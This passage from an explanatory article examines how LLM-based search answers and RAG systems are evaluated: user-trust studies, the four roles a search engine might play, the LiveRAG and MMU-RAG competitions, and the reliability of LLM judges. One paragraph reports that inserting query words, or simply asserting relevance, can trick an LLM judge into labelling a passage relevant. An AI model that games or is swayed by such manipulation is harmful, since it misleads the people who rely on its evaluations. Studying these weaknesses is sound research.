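People also spend less time on the search results that might expose an error than on the generated summary. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the gaze of 36 people viewing copies of Google results pages with a generated summary, called an AI Overview, at the top. On average, they looked at the summary for 27 seconds and at the ranked results for 15, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. Yet of the 33 people who answered a question about trust, 15 found the ranked results more trustworthy, 12 found the summaries more trustworthy, and the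 rest had no clear preference.

Blunt explanations may work better than links alone. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. The better answer drew on relevant passages, while the weaker one covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the LLM's memory. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with truthful explanations, such as a note that an answer had "no traceable origin". They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

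That is a large improvement, but the better answer still failed to win 45% of the time. Some workers preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some dismissed sources as unnecessary for subjective questions. The result also depends heavily on six workers, who made 60% of the comparisons. The weaker answers were not necessarily false, so the experiment measures trust in well-sourced answers more than the ability to spot errors. Łajewska and Balog also knew which answers were weak. A real system would have to work this out itself, and the 2024 experiment suggests that people would often miss its mistakes.

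### What should a good search engine do?

If users' satisfaction does not depend on whether an answer is correct, evaluators need another standard, and to choose one they must decide what the system is for. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia et al., 2025), which Spina co-wrote with researchers in ethics, law and computer science, describes four roles that a search engine might play. It adapts the idea from a well-known account in medical ethics, which contrasts doctors who simply inform patients with doctors who steer them towards a particular treatment.

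The paper is mainly about ranked results and does not propose a score for written answers. Its example query "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans" can still show what would count as a good generated answer under each role.

A Customer Servant gives people what they literally ask for, like a shop assistant who points to the right shelf. The closest existing technology is Boolean search, which returns every document that contains the specified words. By this standard, a summary of pages claiming that vaccines alter DNA would be a good answer.

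A Librarian also uses clues such as location and search history to work out what the person is really looking for, but does not judge it. Coghlan and colleagues think conventional search engines play this role for most queries. A good answer would serve the searcher's goal, whether that is medical advice or more material about the conspiracy theory.

A Journalist tries to leave people with a basic, accurate understanding of the topic, even if that requires facts they did not ask for. An answer to the vaccine query would have to say that the claim is false. Evaluating answers against this role would reward correctness and balance, which the 2023 studies varied, but balance should not extend to falsehoods. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) describe their study of Google searches on topics including "15-minute cities", an urban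 planning idea that has attracted conspiracy theories. On this topic, 12.5% of the AI Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A measure that only counted viewpoints could reward such answers.

A Teacher is meant to encourage deeper understanding and critical thinking, and may hide material judged wrong, harmful or superficial. It might answer the vaccine query by explaining where the belief came from and which cognitive biases sustain it. Researchers would have to evaluate such an answer by measuring what people learned from it.

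The Malbec example shows that user satisfaction can fail as a measure even for a Customer Servant or a Librarian, where it seems natural. Someone who asks for wineries famous for Malbec wants a region that makes it, so the Penedès answer doesn't serve their goal even if they are pleased with it. Evaluators can therefore insist on correctness without imposing their own values, at least when the person wants the truth.

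### Is it paternalistic to guide people?

Coghlan and colleagues use a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic to explore the harder cases, in which a search engine overrides what people want. They prefer the Librarian to the Customer Servant because people often express the same need in different words. Someone looking for a vaccination clinic might type "closest vaccine centre" or "open covid clinic", and literal matching could give very different results for each.

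A Journalist would go further and move accurate information up the ranking, even for people looking for something else. One possible justification is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. COVID-19 was contagious, so even a few misinformed people could endanger many others. The paper describes the Teacher's approach as disproportionate, because people could protect themselves and their families without a deep understanding of the pandemic. It does not present any role as right for every situation.

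The main objection to the Teacher is that it is paternalistic, meaning it interferes with people's choices for their own good. A defender could reply that the search engine forces nobody to read anything and that other results remain further down. But most people look only at the top results, and many may treat a search engine as an authority. A Teacher may also remove some results altogether.

A similar objection applies to the Journalist. Some people read conspiracy theories out of curiosity or to debunk them, and an argument made about a pandemic could extend to misinformation about history and politics. Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. Coghlan and colleagues see risks in leaving this decision to companies, which want profit, or to governments, which may have political motives.

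The problem is more serious for generated answers because a single answer includes some information and omits the rest, while a ranked list leaves other results within reach. Developers also train LLMs to refuse certain requests. For these reasons, Coghlan and colleagues expect something like the Teacher to become the default for LLM-based search. They cite both 2024 papers with Łajewska as evidence that people may not notice when such a system is wrong.

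The comparison with a teacher is only partly convincing, because a chatbot that leaves out information to keep an answer short controls what people read but may not have a teacher's knowledge or aims. The usual defence of paternalism is that the guide knows better, which fails if the chatbot makes errors such as recommending Penedès for Malbec. Coghlan and colleagues suggest links to reliable sources as one possible safeguard, but these help only people who check them.

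## Can a language model replace human judges of generated answers?

If readers often miss factual errors, someone else has to check the answers. Trained annotators can do this, but slowly. In 2025, Spina and four colleagues at RMIT wanted to compare 96 versions of a RAG system on 100 questions before a competition, which meant scoring 9,600 answers. They used an LLM judge, an LLM instructed to score other systems' answers.

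The competition, LiveRAG, was part of SIGIR 2025, a major information retrieval conference. Its organisers used an LLM judge too, but also had people score the leading teams' answers, so the LLM's scores can be compared with human scores on the same questions.

### How LiveRAG scored answers

*SIGIR 2025*, the organisers' report by Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), explains the rules. Each team had two hours to answer 500 new questions from a collection of 15 million web documents. All teams had to use the same model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, to write their answers, so that differences would come from retrieval and prompts. A tool called DataMorgana had used an LLM to write the questions and reference answers from pages in the collection. Twenty-five teams finished.

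The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each reference answer into separate claims and sorted them into direct, useful and useless ones. It then checked every direct or useful claim against the team's answer. A claim scored 1 if the answer implied it, −1 if the answer contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Coverage is a weighted average of these scores:

Coverage = 0.7 × (average for direct claims) + 0.3 × (average for useful claims)

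One question asked whether barefoot outdoor activity is linked to reduced inflammation. According to the reference answer, it is, and contact with the ground lowers markers of inflammation within minutes, increases energy and can reduce jet lag. Suppose the judge identifies three direct claims (there is a link, the markers fall, they fall within minutes) and two useful ones (energy and jet lag). A team's answer matches the reference on the link and the markers but gives the timing as weeks, and it mentions energy but not jet lag. The direct claims score 1, 1 and −1, averaging 0.33, and the useful claims score 1 and 0, averaging 0.5. Coverage is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.38. If the answer had left out the timing, coverage would have been 0.62.

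Relatedness penalizes padding. The judge splits the team's answer into claims and divides the number of direct claims by the total number of direct and useless claims, so four direct claims and one useless one give 0.8. The harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, calculated in the same way as F1, is 0.52 here. The organisers rescaled this mean to a correctness score between −1 and 2.

For faithfulness, each claim in the answer gets its highest score across the retrieved passages, so a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts still gets 1. The answer's score is the average over all its claims.

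This method avoids the worst faults of ROUGE. Rewording isn't penalized if the judge recognizes the meaning, and a reply that says transfer between degrees is automatic would lose points for contradicting the reference. But the method depends on the judge reading both texts correctly.

### Choosing a system with an LLM judge

*RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the RMIT team chose its system, G-RAG. The team did not have the organisers' scoring prompts, so it wrote its own for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gave each answer what the team called a relevance score: 2 for a correct answer with nothing irrelevant in it, 1 for a useful answer with some irrelevant content, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The 100 test questions came from DataMorgana and included 15 that an early version of the system had answered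 wrongly or incompletely.

The 96 versions covered every combination of several design choices, such as the search method, the prompts and the amount of text passed to the model. The team used ANOVA to work out which choices mattered. Question augmentation, which turns the question into extra search queries, had by far the largest effect, with a partial omega squared of 0.757. This statistic estimates how much of the variation a factor explains after setting aside the variation due to other factors.

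The variation was small, however. The paper's figures imply that the average scores for the three augmentation options were typically about 0.06 points from the overall average, on a scale that spans three points. The best option was no augmentation. Rewriting a question could lose important details, as when the model wrongly corrected the name of a startup, Ryse, to "rise".

The team therefore tried another kind of augmentation, in which Falcon3 writes a short hypothetical answer that "could be true" and the system searches with both that answer and the original question. For the barefoot question, an invented answer might mention inflammatory markers, a phrase that a relevant page probably contains but the question does not. The system uses the invented answer only to search, so the answer can help even if it is false.

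On 100 questions, the versions with and without the hypothetical answer tied on average relevance, at 1.75. The new version won 8 questions, lost 7 and tied on 85. On faithfulness it won 12 and lost 14. These results are no reason to prefer either version, although Ran and colleagues call the new one an improvement. G-RAG's later success doesn't show which is better, because the version it replaced never competed.

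The analysis showed that the amount of text passed to the model made no significant difference, so the team cut the limit from 15,000 tokens to 10,000 to save time. It could not show how well G-RAG would handle unanswerable questions like Walert's, because the organisers guaranteed that their collection could answer every question. The RMIT team left that problem for later.

### Where people and the LLM disagreed

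Teams competed in two sessions with different sets of questions, which had 105 questions in common. Annotators rated the 13 leading teams' answers to these shared questions from 0 to 2 on coverage, relatedness and quality, which included length and fluency. The organisers combined the ratings into a Borda score, which rewards a team for each rival it beats on a question. The table shows the top five teams and the last one.

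| Team | Human score | Human rank | LLM correctness | LLM rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT-ADMS | 7.71 | 1 | 1.121 | 3 |
| RAGtifier | 7.35 | 2 | 1.140 | 1 |
| UDInfo | 7.24 | 3 | 1.110 | 4 |
| Magikarp | 7.08 | 4 | 1.122 | 2 |
| Ped100X | 6.23 | 5 | 0.788 | 10 |
| Emorag | 4.68 | 13 | 0.854 | 8 |

The two scores had a correlation of 0.88 across the 13 teams, which Carmel and colleagues regard as support for their LLM judge. But the human ratings decided the prizes and moved RMIT from third place to first.

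The correlation can be high even when the order at the top is wrong. Both methods put the same four leaders well ahead of the rest, and that gap produces much of the correlation. Without those four, the correlation drops to 0.47. Among the four, the methods agreed on the order of only three of the six pairs, which is no better than chance.

The LLM's scores for the four leading teams were also within about 0.03 points of each other. If a team's scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of even 0.5, its average over 105 questions has a standard error of about 0.05. A different set of questions could easily have produced a different order.

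The annotators also considered fluency, which the LLM's correctness score didn't measure. This can't be the whole explanation, because RMIT also had the highest human rating for coverage.

The human judges' ranking is also uncertain. Every average rating in the report equals a whole number of points divided by 104, which suggests that each answer got a single rating and that one question is missing. RMIT scored 168 of a possible 208 points on coverage and RAGtifier scored 162, so a few different ratings could have reversed their order. The report includes no figures on how often annotators agreed.

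The human ratings ease one worry about G-RAG. Its developers had tuned it with the same model that the organisers used as a judge, which might have raised its scores from that model without improving its answers. If so, one would expect people to rank it lower than the LLM did, but they ranked it higher.

### From an LLM judge to live users

Later in 2025 the RMIT team, now with twelve members, entered MMU-RAG, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. According to NeurIPS's *MMU-RAGent* (2025), the organisers combined automatic measures and an LLM judge with human ratings and live votes. For the live votes, users typed any query they liked and compared answers from several systems side by side.

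The team could not prepare for this with synthetic questions alone. Ran, Alaofi and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition*, describe a two-hour session in which 20 people tried two versions of the system. They submitted an average of 17 queries each, marked answers as good or bad, and commented on them. One version searched once before answering, while the other, which the team called an agent, kept searching with new queries until it had enough material.

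The preference ratio, which compares the numbers of good and bad marks, was similar for the two versions. Participants commented that the agent handled complex queries better but was long-winded on simple ones, while the single-search version was concise but weak on questions with several parts. They also commented on perceived bias, tone and the structure of answers.

The team's new system, R2RAG, uses both versions. An LLM first decides whether a query needs more than one Google search. If it doesn't, it goes to the single-search version; otherwise it goes to the agent. The agent stops when it has gathered over 20,000 tokens of text, when the LLM decides the question is covered, or after five rounds. R2RAG runs on one consumer graphics card.

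The session revealed, with little effort, a problem that an average had hidden, but it was not a representative test. The participants included the system's developers and other researchers from their centre, many of them experts in search or machine learning. The paper also does not compare R2RAG with either version alone, so the benefit of routing is plausible but unmeasured.

R2RAG won the award for live evaluation among open-source systems, but the field was small. Only 8 of the 81 registered teams submitted a fully working system, according to the ADM+S Centre's *ADM+S RMIT team win first prize at international RAG challenge* (2025), and some of those may have been in other categories. The scores aren't in the centre's announcement, the team's paper or the organisers' description, so it is unclear how close the result was.

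Live voting can pick up preferences that no reference answer covers, but voters may miss factual errors. Seeing two answers side by side may help, because a contradiction between them at least shows that one is wrong.

### Could an LLM pass as one of the annotators?

Most studies of LLM judges compare them with a single set of human labels, although people often disagree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025), which Spina co-wrote, instead proposes replacing one member of a group of annotators with an LLM and checking whether the group's level of agreement changes.

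They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. The researchers calculate α for the human group, then recalculate it with the LLM replacing each person in turn. They repeat this on many random samples of the items to see how much α varies. Finally, they test whether the average change in α is smaller than a margin based on the difference between two separate groups of people.

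An ordinary significance test tests for a difference, so an LLM could "pass" because there was too little data to find one. The equivalence test instead requires evidence that the change is negligible, which a p-value below 0.05 provides.

The researchers tried GPT-4o mini on two datasets. In MovieLens, people rated films from 1 to 5. In PolitiFact, crowd workers rated the truth of politicians' statements about COVID-19 on a three-level scale. As a control, they also replaced people's labels with random ones.

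| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| α, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α, one replaced by the LLM | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α, one replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| p-value, LLM | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The LLM passed the test for films but failed it for fact-checking. Spina and colleagues suggest that rating films mostly requires familiarity with common opinions, which an LLM learns in training, whereas fact-checking depends on knowledge and evidence.

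The PolitiFact result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The LLM changed α by only 0.002, far less than the margin, and random labels came closer to passing than the LLM. Replacing one person in 43 has little effect whoever the replacement is, and the margin varied between runs by almost its own size. The test probably failed because the data were too noisy. GPT-4o mini avoided calling statements simply true or false and mostly chose the middle category, which is a better sign of a real difference.

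Neither dataset involves generated answers. The researchers considered two collections of relevance judgments, but these did not have enough items labelled by enough of the same people. People in both groups also agreed with each other only a little more than chance, so an LLM that passes by judging as they do may be no more accurate than they are. If most people miss the wrong claim about Malbec, a good judge should disagree with them.

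### The case against LLM judges

Ian Soboroff objects to LLM judges on principle in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He argues that an LLM whose labels count as the truth becomes "a ceiling on performance". A system that is better than the judge will lose points for finding things that the judge gets wrong.

The barefoot question shows how this could happen in LiveRAG. Its reference answer presents a health benefit as established, although there is little evidence for it. An answer that said so would contradict the reference and get a lower coverage score. Human annotators would not fully solve this problem, because they also rated how much of the reference each answer covered. Both the reference's writer and the judge therefore limit how good the evaluation can be.

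*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), by Laura Dietz, RMIT's Oleg Zendel and others, seeks a middle ground by describing 13 ways in which LLMs can damage an evaluation and suggesting how to avoid them. Several such problems are well documented. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) cite experiments in which adding a query's words to a passage, or simply stating that the passage was relevant, could cause an LLM to label it relevant. They also cite evidence that LLM judges can favour systems that use LLMs to reorder search results. G-RAG is such a system, since it uses Falcon3 to assess whether each passage helps to answer the question. LiveRAG reduced the danger by using a different model as the judge and having people check the leading entries.

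There is also a good case for LLM judges. Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, report that they may be better than crowd workers at basic relevance labelling. Human labels are an imperfect standard. When a second set of people relabelled a TREC collection, their labels agreed with the originals at 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On similar yes-or-no labels, one LLM tool's agreement with people was between 0.4 and 0.5.

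Researchers usually care more about whether different sets of labels rank systems in the same order. They measure this with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.90 between the two sets of human labels and 0.87 to 0.94 between the LLM tool's labels and human ones. LLMs are more lenient than people, but this has little effect on the ranking if every system benefits equally.

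Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest a minimum tau of 0.9 for replacing human labels. The tau for LiveRAG's 13 teams is only 0.56. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 13 were the best of 25 and so harder to separate, but developers often need a judge to choose between good systems.

*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that guidelines help. LLM judges that saw only a short query labelled many more documents relevant than judges that also saw a description of what the searcher wanted. The description improved agreement with people even when an LLM had written it. Part of the leniency therefore comes from vague instructions, which are easy to fix.

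Developers often skip such checks, though. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined how 55 papers on AI evaluation reported agreement between judges and found that only 11 used a suitable measure. None of the nine major AI agent benchmarks with automatic grading used one, and their developers generally assumed the grader was valid. Some of the 55 papers were chosen because they were expected to show this problem, so 11 in 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

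### What AI researchers could learn from IR

IR researchers have been relabelling collections and comparing the results for decades, and Demartini and colleagues want them to share that kind of experience. The parallels they draw with the late 1990s, when web search transformed IR, also cover privacy, copyright and efficiency.

Their concern about results that outsiders cannot reproduce applies to LLM judges. LiveRAG's scores came from a commercial model that its developer can change or withdraw. A later team using a different judge could not tell whether a higher score came from a better system or a more lenient judge, unless it also rescored the old answers.

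Demartini and colleagues accept that the comparison has limits. IR is a much smaller field, and it has little experience with data contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material in training. In *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks*, Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury (2026) found measurable contamination in two standard IR benchmarks. LiveRAG's organisers guarded against it by writing new questions and giving teams only two hours to answer them, but those questions can be used this way only once.
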